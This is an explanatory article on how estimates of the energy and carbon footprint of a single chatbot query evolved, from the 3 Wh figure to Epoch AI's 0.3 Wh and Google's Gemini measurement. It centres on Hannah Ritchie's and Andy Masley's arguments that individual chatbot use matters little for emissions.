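# Hannah Ritchie on the energy and carbon footprint of a single ChatGPT query

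## Where the figure of 3 watt-hours per query came from

In May 2025 the data scientist Hannah Ritchie argued in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?* that asking a chatbot questions is a very small part of most people's electricity use and carbon footprint. She had felt a bit guilty about using AI but stopped worrying after looking at the data, and she told readers that they should stop worrying too.

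Ritchie is deputy editor and science outreach lead at Our World in Data, a website that publishes research and data on global problems. Ritchie has also written two books on the environment, *Not the End of the World* and *Clearing the Air*. The argument about chatbots appeared in Ritchie's newsletter, Sustainability by Numbers.

Calculating the footprint of a query (one message to a chatbot and its answer) starts with the electricity it uses. For about two years the usual figure was 3 watt-hours, which people mostly quoted as "ten times a Google search". Later estimates are far lower. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated roughly 0.3 watt-hours in early 2025, and *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates, gives 0.34 for a short chat answer. Ritchie's first calculations still used the older figure.

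### The units, by way of a desk lamp

A watt is a rate of energy use equal to one joule per second. A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. A 10-watt desk lamp uses 10 Wh an hour, so a query of 3 Wh would light it for 18 minutes. Google's figure for a search, 0.3 Wh, would light it for 108 seconds, according to Full Fact's *How energy intensive is a Google search?*. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on a household bill. A billion kilowatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh), a convenient unit for countries and whole industries.

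The 3 Wh figure covers only inference, which means running a finished model to produce an answer. It excludes training, the computation that creates the model. Gilbert (2025), in *Is ChatGPT bad for the environment?*, gives an estimate of 1,287,000 kWh for training GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

A lamp's carbon emissions depend on the grid that powers it. A grid's carbon intensity is the grams of CO2 equivalent it emits per kilowatt-hour, and according to Epoch AI, French electricity is five to ten times less carbon-intensive than that of most countries. The same query can therefore cause very different emissions depending on where the data centre is.

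The energy used by a chatbot query can be estimated from the bottom up or from the top down. A bottom-up estimate multiplies the power that the hardware draws by the time it spends on each query. A top-down estimate takes the total energy used by data centres and divides it among everything they do. Both methods require an outsider to guess at some of the inputs. Science Feedback's *Training and using ChatGPT uses a lot of energy* examined a widely shared claim from February 2025 and found that OpenAI had not released enough data for anyone to know the true figure.

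Energy use per query, energy use per person and AI's total energy use are separate quantities, and one can be tiny while another is large. Gilbert complains that press coverage often links per-query statistics directly to reports of data centres straining the grid.

### A remark about money and a blog post from 2009

The "ten times" figure comes from John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In February 2023 he told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, probably cost ten times more than a standard keyword search. The Japan Times (2023) printed the story on 23 February, and VOA's *Google Grits Over AI Costs* has a fuller version.

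The story is about how AI answers might affect Alphabet's profit margins. It opens with the $100 billion in market value that the company had just lost after a chatbot's mistake. Morgan Stanley had estimated that each Google search cost about a fifth of a cent. Ten times that is two cents, which fits the statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that ChatGPT cost a couple of cents or more per conversation. So Hennessy's ratio was reasonable as a remark about money. But the analysts in the story attributed the expense to computing power, and above all to billions of dollars' worth of chips, whose price a company must spread over several years. The story mentions electricity in only one sentence, as a further cost. Hennessy also expected the gap to close, calling inference costs "a couple year problem at worst".

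The other figure in the calculation dates from 11 January 2009, when Google published a blog post by Urs Hölzle, a senior vice president, responding to press claims that a typical search used half the energy needed to boil a kettle and emitted 7 grams of CO2. Hölzle put the average search at 0.0003 kWh (0.3 Wh, or about a kilojoule) and 0.2 grams of CO2, which implies a carbon intensity of roughly 670 grams per kilowatt-hour. Each server that handled a query worked on it for a few thousandths of a second, and the energy figure also included earlier work, such as building the search index.

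Multiply the two and the result is 10 × 0.3 Wh = 3 Wh.

That is weak evidence, mainly because a ratio of costs is not a ratio of energies. If chips account for most of the cost of a chatbot's answer, but something else accounts for most of the cost of a search, the energy ratio could be well above or below ten. The search figure was also 14 years old by 2023. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) traced the number back to these two sources in *Misinformation by Omission*. They point out that search engines in 2009 matched words with far simpler methods than the neural networks used now, and that Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI or with Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing, and so was speaking second-hand.

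Nobody outside Google knows whether the energy used per search has risen or fallen since. Gilbert notes that AI-written summaries in the results could have raised it, and better chips and data centres could have lowered it. The ratios in Vanderbauwhede's *Emissions from ChatGPT are much higher than from conventional search (updated)* imply only about 0.04 Wh for a more recent search. Ten times that would be 0.4 Wh. Vanderbauwhede concludes that ChatGPT uses at least 24 times as much energy as a search, but the multiple means little by itself because it grows when searches become more efficient, even if the chatbot's consumption stays the same.

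The two figures also differ in scope. Google's 0.3 Wh includes a share of the energy used beforehand to index the web, while the chatbot's 3 Wh leaves out training.

### De Vries's paper and a second route to the same number

The estimate of about 3 Wh per interaction might have drawn little attention if it had not appeared in a paper by Alex de Vries, "The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence", which the energy journal *Joule* published in October 2023. The paper gave the figure the standing of a peer-reviewed source. De Vries was then a data scientist at the Dutch central bank and a doctoral candidate. The paper's best-known result, as Scientific American reported it, was that if the chipmaker Nvidia shipped 1.5 million AI servers a year by 2027, those machines would use at least 85.4 TWh annually when running at full capacity.

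De Vries had more to go on than Hennessy's remark. Epoch AI traces the estimate to a cost model that Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, had published in February of that year for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. They calculated that OpenAI needed 3,617 servers, with 28,936 of Nvidia's A100 chips between them, to serve 13 million daily users who each received 15 responses. De Vries turned the hardware into energy by assuming that every chip, with its share of the server, drew its maximum of about 800 watts:

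- 28,936 chips × 800 W × 24 hours ≈ 556,000 kWh a day
- 13 million users × 15 responses = 195 million responses a day
- 556,000 kWh ÷ 195 million ≈ 2.85 Wh per response

This bottom-up estimate almost exactly matches the result of multiplying Hennessy's ratio by the figure in Google's blog post. The match is much weaker confirmation than it appears, because the inputs to the cost model were also guesses (Patel and Ahmad asked readers to challenge them) and some were far from ordinary use.

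The assumption about answer length matters most. Language models produce text in tokens, pieces of about three quarters of a word, and the energy of an answer rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. Patel and Ahmad assumed 2,000 tokens per response, or about 1,500 words. Epoch AI cites a large collection of real chatbot conversations in which the average response was 261 tokens. Scaling the 2.85 Wh in proportion, with the same 2023 chips and nothing else changed, gives about 0.4 Wh. The power assumption also raises the estimate. Patel and Ahmad assumed that the hardware would sit idle half the time, but the conversion to energy counts every chip as drawing full power around the clock.

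The ratio of two services' costs is weak evidence of the ratio of their energy use, because electricity is probably a small part of the cost. In their cost model, Patel and Ahmad priced a chip at $1 an hour. Assuming electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an hour at 800 watts would cost 8 cents, or about a twelfth of that price.

A measurement also seemed to support the figure. Luccioni and other colleagues had found that BLOOM, an open model of similar size, used about 4 Wh per query. Epoch AI objects that BLOOM was running as a research project in 2022, with few requests and no batching, the standard practice of processing many users' queries together. A commercial service spreads the power each chip uses over many more queries.

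When de Vries made the estimate, OpenAI had published nothing better, and 3 Wh was a defensible upper figure for long answers on early hardware. People then mistakenly repeated it for years as a measurement of ordinary use.

Luccioni and colleagues collected 100 news articles that Google News returned in April 2025 for the search "ChatGPT energy consumption". Of these, 53 gave the 3 Wh figure or the ten-times comparison, and only 5 explicitly called for transparency or caution. Respectable institutions repeated the number too. Gilbert, writing for a Cambridge policy institute, took 0.0029 kWh (2.9 Wh) per query from the Electric Power Research Institute, an American non-profit. The opening summary of Ligozat and de Vries's article in *Generative AI* attributes the ten-times comparison to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, although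 de Vries is one of the article's two authors.

### Ritchie's first article, November 2024

Ritchie also used the rule. Readers of the newsletter had requested AI more than any other topic for a year before Ritchie covered it in *What's the impact of artificial intelligence on energy demand?* in November 2024. Ritchie had waited because the data was poor, and wrote that without good data "I'm just wand-waving". Ritchie decided to write the article partly because of new IEA projections and partly out of irritation at headlines that quoted large-sounding amounts of energy or water with nothing to compare them to.

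The article is about total electricity use. Data centres used around 1 to 2% of the world's electricity, and the IEA estimated their 2022 use at 460 TWh, including cryptocurrency. AI's share appeared small, because de Vries had calculated that all the AI servers Nvidia delivered in 2023 would use 5 to 10 TWh a year at full capacity.

Ritchie used the ten-times rule only in a thought experiment, also taken from de Vries. If every Google search became a chatbot query, the company's annual electricity use would rise from 18 to 29 TWh, which Ritchie judged "Not insignificant, but not huge". (Morgan Stanley's count of 3.3 trillion searches a year, at 3 Wh each, gives about 10 TWh, close to the increase of 11.) She wrote that "it's thought" the rule holds, and explained in a footnote that she chose this wording deliberately because the claim came from Alphabet's chairman. The article's main conclusion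 doesn't depend on the rule, because the 1 to 2% figure comes from studies of data centres rather than from any estimate for a single query.

Much of the argument against alarm was historical. In 1999 *Forbes* warned, in an article headlined "Dig more coal — the PCs are coming", that a billion computers on the web would need as much electricity as the entire capacity of the United States. Computer use grew, but the predicted demand for power did not follow. Between 2010 and 2018 the computing done in data centres rose by more than 550% while their energy use rose by 6%, so the energy per unit of computing must have fallen by over 80%. This precedent depends on efficiency keeping pace with use, which Ritchie did not expect to happen with AI. She wrote that demand would grow, but "possibly less than many assume."

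Ritchie relied on the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2024*, which projected that data centres would add 223 TWh of electricity demand between 2023 and 2030, out of a worldwide increase of more than 6,000 TWh. Industry, electric cars and air conditioning would each add more than data centres. Ritchie called the projections very uncertain and noted that the IEA had badly underestimated solar power and electric vehicles in the past. The IEA has since raised its forecast. Its later base case, which Bahi cites, projects that data centre demand will rise from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030, more than twice the increase projected earlier.

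Ritchie's warning about local grids did not depend on those projections. Data centres cluster, so a small share of world demand can be a large share of one region's. They used about 17% of electricity in Ireland at the time, and over 10% in more than five American states. Microsoft had just made a deal to reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The plant's 7.2 TWh a year would be only 0.2% of American electricity, but a very large load for the grid that has to carry it. Companies can also build a data centre much faster than anyone can build the power plants and lines to supply it.

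Gilbert gives two examples of what this can mean. In 2022 the Greater London Authority warned housebuilders that new homes in three west London boroughs might wait 13 years for a grid connection because data centres along the M4 motorway had taken the capacity. A year later the Norwegian ammunition maker Nammo could not expand production for Ukraine because a data centre serving TikTok had taken the spare electricity near its factory.

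## May 2025: Ritchie's calculation and Andy Masley's essays

Ritchie's November article was about data centres as a whole, but readers also wanted to know how their own use of ChatGPT affected the climate. Andy Masley had answered most of that question before she did, in a long essay published in January 2025, *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*. Masley has a physics degree, taught the subject for seven years and ran Effective Altruism DC, the Washington group of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. At the end of April he added a "cheat sheet" of replies to common objections under the same title.

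### Masley's two essays

Masley argued that people can use chatbots as much as they like without harming the planet, and that worrying about it takes time away from serious climate problems. He wrote the essay after people at several parties criticized him for using ChatGPT. He accepted most of the alarming statistics then circulating, including one that ChatGPT used as much energy as 20,000 American households, but complained that nobody divided them by the number of users. ChatGPT was answering about a billion messages a day, so it answered about 50,000 messages with the energy one household used in a day.

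Both essays originally assumed 3 Wh per query, which doesn't fit the household statistic. An average American household uses about 28,000 Wh a day, so a billion messages a day at 3 Wh each would use as much electricity as more than 100,000 households. Either a message used much less than 3 Wh, or the statistic dated from when ChatGPT had far fewer users.

Masley mainly compared a query with ordinary activities. In the original cheat sheet, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on 29 April, he wrote that giving up one flight to Europe would save as much as giving up 3.5 million queries. Masley also criticised the comparison with a Google search. He pointed out that a digital clock draws a million times as much power as an analogue watch, but nobody should feel guilty about owning a clock.

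By April, Masley considered the 3 Wh figure "likely wrong". He said so in the original version of his cheat sheet, which Doug Belshaw quoted in order to attack it in *Oh I'm using more energy*. Masley cited Epoch AI's lower estimate there but kept 3 Wh as an upper bound, "to be charitable to ChatGPT's critics". He has since rewritten the cheat sheet around 0.3 Wh, and in a note at the top of the long essay he tells readers to assume that ChatGPT is ten times as efficient as the essay supposed. In *AI and the environment*, he stands by the original arguments but concedes that much of the data is out of date. The long essay now mixes old and new figures. He still lists "10 times as much as a Google search" among the claims he accepts, but further down he says a prompt uses as much energy as a Google search did in 2009.

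### What Ritchie took from Masley

Ritchie's article appeared in the first week of May. Willison linked to it on 6 May and thought Ritchie had a lot more credibility on the subject than he or Masley did.

Ritchie usually does all the calculations for an article from scratch. This time she checked Masley's assumptions and found that they relied on many of the rules of thumb she would have used. She then summarized his work, added her own comparisons for Britain, and referred readers to him for the details. The 3 Wh figure and the article's main chart both come from Masley, so their agreement is not independent evidence of how much energy a query uses.

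Ritchie and Masley differ most in tone. In the current cheat sheet, Masley answers whether to limit ChatGPT use for the climate's sake with "a resounding and conclusive 'No'". He also calls the numbers "completely clear and final", which is hard to defend for a figure he has already cut by 90%. Elsewhere, in *Replies to criticisms of my posts on ChatGPT & the environment*, he called the data "pretty shockingly murky and unclear". Both descriptions could be fair if he meant that the conclusion holds despite a tenfold error, which it probably does for ordinary chat. Ritchie was more careful, admitting that she did not know the true figure and listing the uses her reassurance did not cover.

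### The electricity sum

Ritchie compares a query's energy use with a country's electricity supply per person, which includes power for offices, trains and factories as well as homes. In the UK this is about 4,500 kWh a year, or roughly 12,000 Wh a day. A single 3 Wh query is 0.00007% of the yearly amount.

Ten queries a day use 30 Wh, which Ritchie gives as 0.2% of the daily supply (0.25% would be closer). A hundred use 300 Wh, or around 2%. Americans use about three times as much electricity per person, so the same queries make up a smaller share.

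| Queries a day | UK, at 3 Wh each | US, at 3 Wh each | UK, at 0.3 Wh each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| 100 | about 2% | 0.9% | about 0.2% |

Ritchie called daily use a "rounding error" for anyone but an extreme power user, which is fair for ten queries. A hundred queries at 3 Wh each would run a 10-watt desk lamp for 30 hours. That is still small but not trivial, though she expected very few people to send that many. The shares would be larger against household electricity alone, but comparing with the whole supply is reasonable because a data centre's power never appears on the user's household bill.

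### The carbon sum and its 3 grams

For carbon, Ritchie did not convert the 3 Wh into emissions. She took a separate estimate of 2 to 3 grams of CO2 per query and used the higher end:

- 3 g × 10 queries × 365 days = 10,950 g, or about 11 kg a year
- 11 kg ÷ 7 tonnes ≈ 0.16%

The 7 tonnes are the average British footprint from energy and industry, including emissions from making imported goods. For an American, whose footprint is larger, the share is 0.07%.

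Both calculations start from a 3 by coincidence. The carbon estimate comes from *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, in which Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) compared chatbots with human writers. They took 0.382 g for running a query from an informal online estimate, then added a share of the emissions from training. Training GPT-3 had emitted 552 tonnes. They assumed that OpenAI repeated the entire training every month while ChatGPT answered 10 million queries a day, or 300 million a month, which gives 1.84 g per query. The total is about 2.2 g, more than four fifths of it from training.

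This is why the figure is higher than 3 Wh of electricity alone could explain. For an image generator, Tomlinson and colleagues converted 4.5 Wh into 1.9 g, and at that rate 3 Wh would emit about 1.3 g. To emit 3 g, that electricity would have to come from a grid that emits 1,000 grams per kilowatt-hour, roughly as much as a coal power station.

The training share was probably far too high by 2025, because a billion messages a day is a hundred times the traffic that Tomlinson and colleagues assumed. But newer models took much more energy to train. Masley's figure for GPT-4 is 50 million kWh, almost 40 times the estimate for GPT-3. On 15 May, shortly after Ritchie's article, Masley (2025) published *Things I got wrong in my ChatGPT/environment posts*, which cut his guess of how many prompts GPT-4 had answered from 200 billion to 50 billion. This raised training's share from about 0.3 to 1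 Wh per prompt, and the total from 3.3 to 4 Wh.

Even 4 Wh would emit only about 1.4 g at the carbon intensity Masley now uses, half of Ritchie's 3 g. So the 11 kg estimate was probably at least double what it should have been, even if the 3 Wh was right. Masley now puts a prompt's total emissions at 0.28 g. This includes training, chip manufacturing, idle time and cooling, and accounts for data centres using electricity that is 48% more carbon-intensive than average. At that rate, ten prompts a day would emit about 1 kg a year.

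### Fifty thousand questions

To show how little this is, Ritchie reprinted a chart to which Masley had added one bar. The original, by the charity Founders Pledge, shows how many tonnes of CO2 a person avoids through changes such as living without a car for a year. Masley's bar shows the saving from asking ChatGPT 50,000 fewer questions, or ten fewer a day for almost 14 years. That saving is smaller than those from recycling, reusing plastic bags or replacing lightbulbs.

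Masley calculated the bar from the electricity alone, which makes it a little over 50 kg. At Ritchie's 3 g per query, which the same article uses for its carbon sum, it would be 150 kg, almost three times as much. Both figures are far below the large items. According to Lund University's *Four lifestyle choices most reduce your carbon footprint*, a plant-based diet saves about 0.8 tonnes a year and skipping a transatlantic return flight saves 1.6 tonnes. Giving up ten queries a day saves 11 kg a year at 3 g per query, so it would take 73 years to match one year of the diet and 145 years to match the flight.

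Belshaw objected that Masley's charts compare things people do at very different rates. For example, someone who uses a chatbot as their main search engine will prompt it far more often than they download a phone app. This is a good objection to charts of single uses, but it is weaker against the 50,000 questions, because that number already covers years of regular use. A person who sent 137 queries a day would reach it in one year and could then compare the bars directly.

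### The argument and its limits

Ritchie argued that chatting with an AI accounts for a tiny part of a person's footprint, even on estimates that are probably too high. People have limited attention for cutting emissions, and changes to diet, home heating, cars and flights can often save tonnes a year. So a person who worries about a few queries while eating beef, heating the house with gas and driving a petrol car "will get nowhere". Ritchie added that rationing queries might do net harm, because people would lose the benefits of the answers.

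That last point depends on the answers being useful. Masley said explicitly that if chatbots were useless, people should stop using them, however small the emissions.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that worrying about ChatGPT distracts people from larger sources of emissions. Neither Ritchie nor Masley gives evidence that people who avoid ChatGPT do less about their heating or flights, and some may well do more. The conclusion that giving up ChatGPT saves almost nothing doesn't depend on this claim. Whether tiny savings add up across a billion users is a separate dispute.

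Masley also made two arguments that Ritchie left out. *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad* estimates that it takes about 1,000 prompts to raise a person's daily emissions by 1%. Reading the answers, at 100 words each, would take six and a half hours, during which the reader is not driving or doing anything else that uses much energy. The argument about reading time holds only while a person reads everything the model writes.

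His argument from price is weaker, because the price rules out enormous consumption but doesn't show that consumption is tiny. Masley reasoned that OpenAI could not be using much more energy per user than other online services if a ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month. But at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, $20 buys 200 kWh, or more than 6,000 Wh a day, which is over half of Ritchie's daily figure for a person in Britain.

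Ritchie's reassurance applied to regular and fairly heavy users of text chatbots, but not to people who generate a lot of video or audio. She had no figures for either but expected them to use significantly more energy. She had read that generating an image took about as much energy as a text query. Masley now gives about 1.22 Wh for an image, four times the figure for text, with large error bars.

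She also wrote that AI's total energy demand is a problem, similar in size to that of other sectors that need to electrify, such as cars and heating. This is consistent with the rest of the article if chatbots account for only a small part of AI's electricity, as she believed, but the evidence for that was thin. An early version of the long essay put the share at 1 to 3%, based on an estimate that ChatGPT used 109 million kWh a year. A billion messages a day add up to that total only if each uses 0.3 Wh. At 3 Wh, the essay's own assumption, the share would have been roughly 9 to 18%.

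### How Epoch AI arrived at 0.3 watt-hours

Epoch AI published its estimate on 7 February 2025, three months before Ritchie's article. Like de Vries's, it is a bottom-up estimate, but it starts from the arithmetic a model must do to write an answer. The model was GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model. A model's parameters are the numbers that it learns in training, and many models use only some of them (the active parameters) to produce each token. The calculation goes as follows:

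- **Length of the answer:** 500 tokens, or about 400 words.
- **Active parameters:** 100 billion, a quarter of an assumed total of 400 billion.
- **Operations:** 2 per active parameter per token, so 2 × 100 billion × 500 = 100 trillion.
- **Chip time:** an Nvidia H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second, so the answer needs about 0.1 seconds at full speed. At a more realistic 10% of full speed, it needs 1 second.
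- **Power:** up to 1,500 watts per chip, including its share of the server and the building. At 70% of that maximum, the draw is 1,050 watts.
- **Energy:** 1,050 watts × 1 second = 1,050 joules, or about 0.3 Wh.

The shorter answer accounts for a factor of four in the tenfold difference from de Vries's figure, and the smaller number of active parameters (100 billion instead of 175 billion) accounts for another factor of 1.75. The newer chip and lower assumed power account for the remaining factor of about 1.4.

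Epoch AI tried to err on the high side throughout. Its figure of 500 tokens is nearly twice the average in real conversations, and 400 billion parameters is the top of its range for GPT-4o. Its assumption that the chips run at 10% of full speed is less clearly pessimistic. Epoch AI supported it with the prices that companies charged to run Llama 3.1 405B, an open model of known size. At full speed, the chips would have cost these companies about 22 cents per million tokens, but they charged $3.50, about 16 times as much. If they made no profit, the speed would be closer to 6% and the energy per query almost 0.5 Wh, but profits could explain part of the gap.

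Other plausible assumptions gave results as low as 0.1 Wh or as high as 1 to 4 Wh. The old figure of 3 Wh is therefore unlikely but still possible.

Long inputs increase the estimate far more. Before it answers, a model works out how the tokens in the input relate to one another, and with the standard method this work grows with the square of the input's length. Epoch AI estimated about 2.5 Wh for an input of 10,000 tokens, similar to a long magazine article, and almost 40 Wh for 100,000 tokens, or about 200 pages. The model stores the results, so it doesn't have to repeat this work for follow-up questions about the same document.

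Ritchie included long inputs in a chart but said she knew nobody who gave ChatGPT an entire book to read. Uploading ten documents of that length a day would use 400 Wh, which is more than 3% of Britain's daily electricity supply per person and more than a hundred ordinary queries would use at the old estimate.

Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, also use more energy. In an informal test of five questions, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini produced about 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. If each token took the same energy, a query to one of these reasoning models would use about 0.75 Wh.

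### Why Ritchie calculated with 3 and bet on 0.3

Ritchie was not certain that 0.3 Wh was the best new figure, but she would "bet that the real number is closer to 0.3 than to 3 Wh". She still used 3 Wh, the figure in Masley's essays and her own November article, for her main calculations, and called this choice "incredibly conservative". If ten queries a day hardly matter at 3 Wh each, they matter even less at 0.3 Wh, so a reader who distrusted Epoch AI's lower estimate could still accept her conclusion.

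This was a sound way to argue, but it also repeated an outdated number under a trusted name. And a high figure for a short text query can still understate people's energy use if they move on to uses that need much more energy than that. Ritchie found it "crazy" that people outside the companies were still arguing over a factor of ten when the companies knew the answer.

So far she would be winning the bet. In June 2025 Altman said that a ChatGPT prompt used about 0.34 Wh, as Willison noted in an update. In July 2026 Epoch AI published a new guide by Nikita Ostrovsky. *What you need to know about AI energy use* put the energy for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message at around 0.6 Wh. Unlike the 2025 estimate, this figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

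## August 2025 to February 2026: Google's measurement and the household comparisons

In May Ritchie had promised to revisit the subject when better figures appeared. On 21 August 2025 Google published a measurement of the energy that Gemini, its AI assistant, uses to answer a typical text prompt. In *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?*, Ritchie (2025) reviewed this measurement and three other sets of figures published since her first article. Her main conclusion did not change, but she now thought 3 Wh per query was probably too high.

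### OpenAI, Mistral and MIT Technology Review

In a June blog post quoted by Willison (2025), Sam Altman wrote in parentheses that "the average query" uses 0.34 Wh, but he gave no method. Ritchie took the figure "with a pinch of salt" because she could not tell whether it confirmed Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh or whether Altman had wanted a number and borrowed that one. Her caution was sensible, since nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the 0.34 Wh includes cooling, idle machines or very long answers.

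The French company Mistral had explained more. It worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's ecological transition agency on a life-cycle assessment of its model Mistral Large 2, which counted the impact of making the hardware as well as running it. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) puts a 400-token answer at 1.14 g of CO2 equivalent, but gives no figure in watt-hours.

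Ritchie called Mistral AI's figure of 1.14 g very low. She also thought it appeared to include training, which might help explain why it was so far above Google's. But training can't explain the gap, because Mistral AI describes the 1.14 g as the marginal impact of inference and separately reports 20,400 tonnes for the model's training and first 18 months of use.

The third set came from *MIT Technology Review*, where James O'Donnell and Casey Crownhart had published an investigation in May. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would not give them useful numbers, as Willison noted, so they turned to open models. They doubled the figure for the chips' energy use to allow for cooling and other equipment. Masley quotes the results in *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*. An answer from the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 used 114 joules (0.03 Wh) after doubling,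 and one from the largest used 6,706 joules (1.9 Wh).

Ritchie gave 0.93 Wh for an average Llama answer, but that is the figure for the largest model before the doubling, so it leaves out half the estimated energy. Her range for images, 0.3 to 1.2 Wh, doubles only the upper figure. With the lower figure also doubled, a standard image used 0.6 Wh and a higher-quality one 1.2 Wh.

Video used far more energy, at 3.4 million joules (944 Wh) for a five-second clip, or about 8% of Britain's daily electricity supply per person. Ritchie attributed this figure to OpenAI's Sora, but Willison identifies the model as CogVideoX. Ritchie doubted that video used so much energy, but decided to assume that it used a lot until better estimates appeared. In the investigation's own example, a person who asks 15 questions, makes ten images and generates three short videos uses 2.9 kWh in a day. Masley calculated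 that the videos account for 98% of it.

### How Google measured a Gemini prompt

Google's engineers could measure the energy used by prompts directly, while outsiders had to guess it. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) first identified every model behind the Gemini app, including the supporting models that classify and route prompts. They then found the machines running each model and recorded the power passing through their power supplies. Finally, they added the data centre's overhead and divided the total by the number of prompts, over periods of a day or longer.

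For May 2025 they arrived at 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt:

- **AI chips:** 0.14 Wh
- **Processors and memory in the host machines:** 0.06 Wh
- **Idle machines, kept ready for surges and failures:** 0.02 Wh
- **Cooling, power conversion and other overhead:** 0.02 Wh

Mytton stresses in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google measured this energy in production rather than modelling it. That is a large advantage over estimates built on assumptions, such as Epoch AI's. The breakdown also shows that total energy was about 1.7 times the energy of the chips alone, so *MIT Technology Review*'s doubling of chip energy was a reasonable rule, if slightly high.

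Elsworth and colleagues left out images, video, training, data storage, users' devices and the networks that carry prompts to Google. They judged the energy used by networks inside the data centre to be negligible for text, although The Decoder notes that it matters more for complex requests.

Google's "median" is the average energy per prompt for one model, not the energy used by the middle prompt. Elsworth and colleagues calculated each model's average energy per prompt, ranked the models by that average, counted through the prompts to the halfway point, and reported the average for the model that served the prompt there. For example, if one model answered 60% of prompts at an average of 0.24 Wh and a larger one answered the other 40% at an average of 2 Wh, the median by this method would be 0.24 Wh, but the mean would be about 0.94 Wh.

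Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small number of very demanding prompts would distort the mean. The median suits a description of ordinary use, but multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would not give Gemini's total consumption. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, told Crownhart (2025, *In a first, Google has released data on how much energy*) that one example of a heavier request is feeding in dozens of books and asking for a detailed synopsis. Ritchie asked Google about Deep Research, a feature that produces long researched reports, but the company had no separate figure for it.

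Google also reported that the median prompt used 33 times less energy than a year earlier. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to improvements in the models and a factor of 1.4 to keeping machines busier. Some of the drop may reflect a change in which model handled the median prompt, since they list smaller models such as Gemini Flash among the reasons for the gains.

Multiplying 0.24 Wh by 33 gives about 8 Wh for May 2024, although Ritchie writes 9. She took this as a sign that 3 Wh had been a reasonable estimate for the previous year and that efficiency gains had since made it outdated. This is weak evidence, because 8 Wh is well over twice 3 Wh and describes Gemini, not ChatGPT. Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh was for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Either Gemini was then far less efficient than ChatGPT, or at least one of the two estimates is badly wrong.

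### Purchased clean power and the 0.03 grams

Ritchie was surprised by how low Google's carbon figure was. At 0.03 g per prompt, it was about a hundredth of the 3 g she had used in May. Dividing 0.03 g by 0.24 Wh gives a carbon intensity of 125 g per kilowatt-hour, but the total also includes emissions from making the hardware. Elsworth and colleagues calculated it as follows:

- **Electricity:** 0.24 Wh × 94 g per kWh ≈ 0.023 g
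- **Hardware and other direct emissions:** 0.010 g
- **Total:** 0.033 g, which they round to 0.03 g

The 94 g is low because Google subtracts clean power it has bought. The grids supplying its data centres emitted an average of 345 g per kilowatt-hour in 2024, and Google subtracted 251 g for its purchases. Accountants call the lower figure "market-based" and the higher one "location-based". Many of the purchases are long-term contracts for the output of a wind or solar farm at a fixed price. As Ritchie explains, the electricity doesn't necessarily reach Google's data centres, but the contracts give clean energy projects funding and a buyer.

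At the average emissions rate of the American grid, a prompt's footprint is almost three times Google's figure. EPA's *eGRID Summary Tables 2023* (2025) gives that rate as 770.9 pounds of CO2 equivalent per megawatt-hour, or about 350 g per kilowatt-hour. The electricity for a prompt then emits 0.084 g, and the total with hardware is 0.094 g. Climatiq's *Electricity supplied from grid* (2026) gives 341 g per kilowatt-hour for 2024, which hardly changes the result.

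The right rate depends on the question. If Google's contracts lead to wind farms that nobody would otherwise have built, the company deserves some credit for them. But the contracts don't change which power stations are running when a person sends a prompt. For the effect of one more prompt, even the grid average may be too low, because nuclear plants and wind farms usually run regardless of demand, and fossil fuel plants tend to meet any extra. EPA's average for plants whose output varies with demand is about 626 g per kilowatt-hour, which would bring the prompt's emissions to 0.16 g. Ten such prompts a day would emit 0.6 kg a year, less than 0.01% of the average British footprint.

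Google's clean-energy purchases also make the reported 44-fold fall in emissions per prompt look larger. Its market-based intensity fell from 135 to 94 g in a year, but the location-based figure fell only from 366 to 345 g. Recalculating both years with the location-based figures gives a fall of about 35-fold. The same calculation gives roughly 3.3 g for the median prompt of May 2024, close to the number Ritchie had used for ChatGPT.

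### The critics and Ritchie's range

Jae-Won Chung, who helps run a public ranking of models by energy use, told Crownhart that Google's study was "the most comprehensive analysis so far". Sasha Luccioni, who also measures AI's energy use, welcomed it but pointed out that Google had not revealed how many prompts Gemini receives, a figure people would need to calculate its total energy use. She wanted a standard test that would let outsiders compare models.

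Calma's *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops* reports harsher criticism from Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, and Alex de Vries-Gao, the de Vries who made the 2023 estimate of 3 Wh. Both said that Google should have published location-based emissions too. They also thought it unfair to compare a median with earlier estimates that were averages, and objected that Google counted only the water its data centres use for cooling, leaving out the water used by power stations.

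The complaint about carbon is justified, though readers can correct the figure because the paper includes the location-based rate. Ren's objection that Google did not publish the length of its prompts is harder to resolve, because without it nobody can tell whether 0.24 Wh is typically the energy used for two sentences or two pages.

De Vries-Gao also argued that the study was "not telling the complete story" because Google's total emissions were still growing. They rose by 11% in 2024, according to Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025), partly because of AI hardware manufacturing and data centre construction. This is a serious point about the company's growth, but it doesn't show that the figure for one prompt is wrong.

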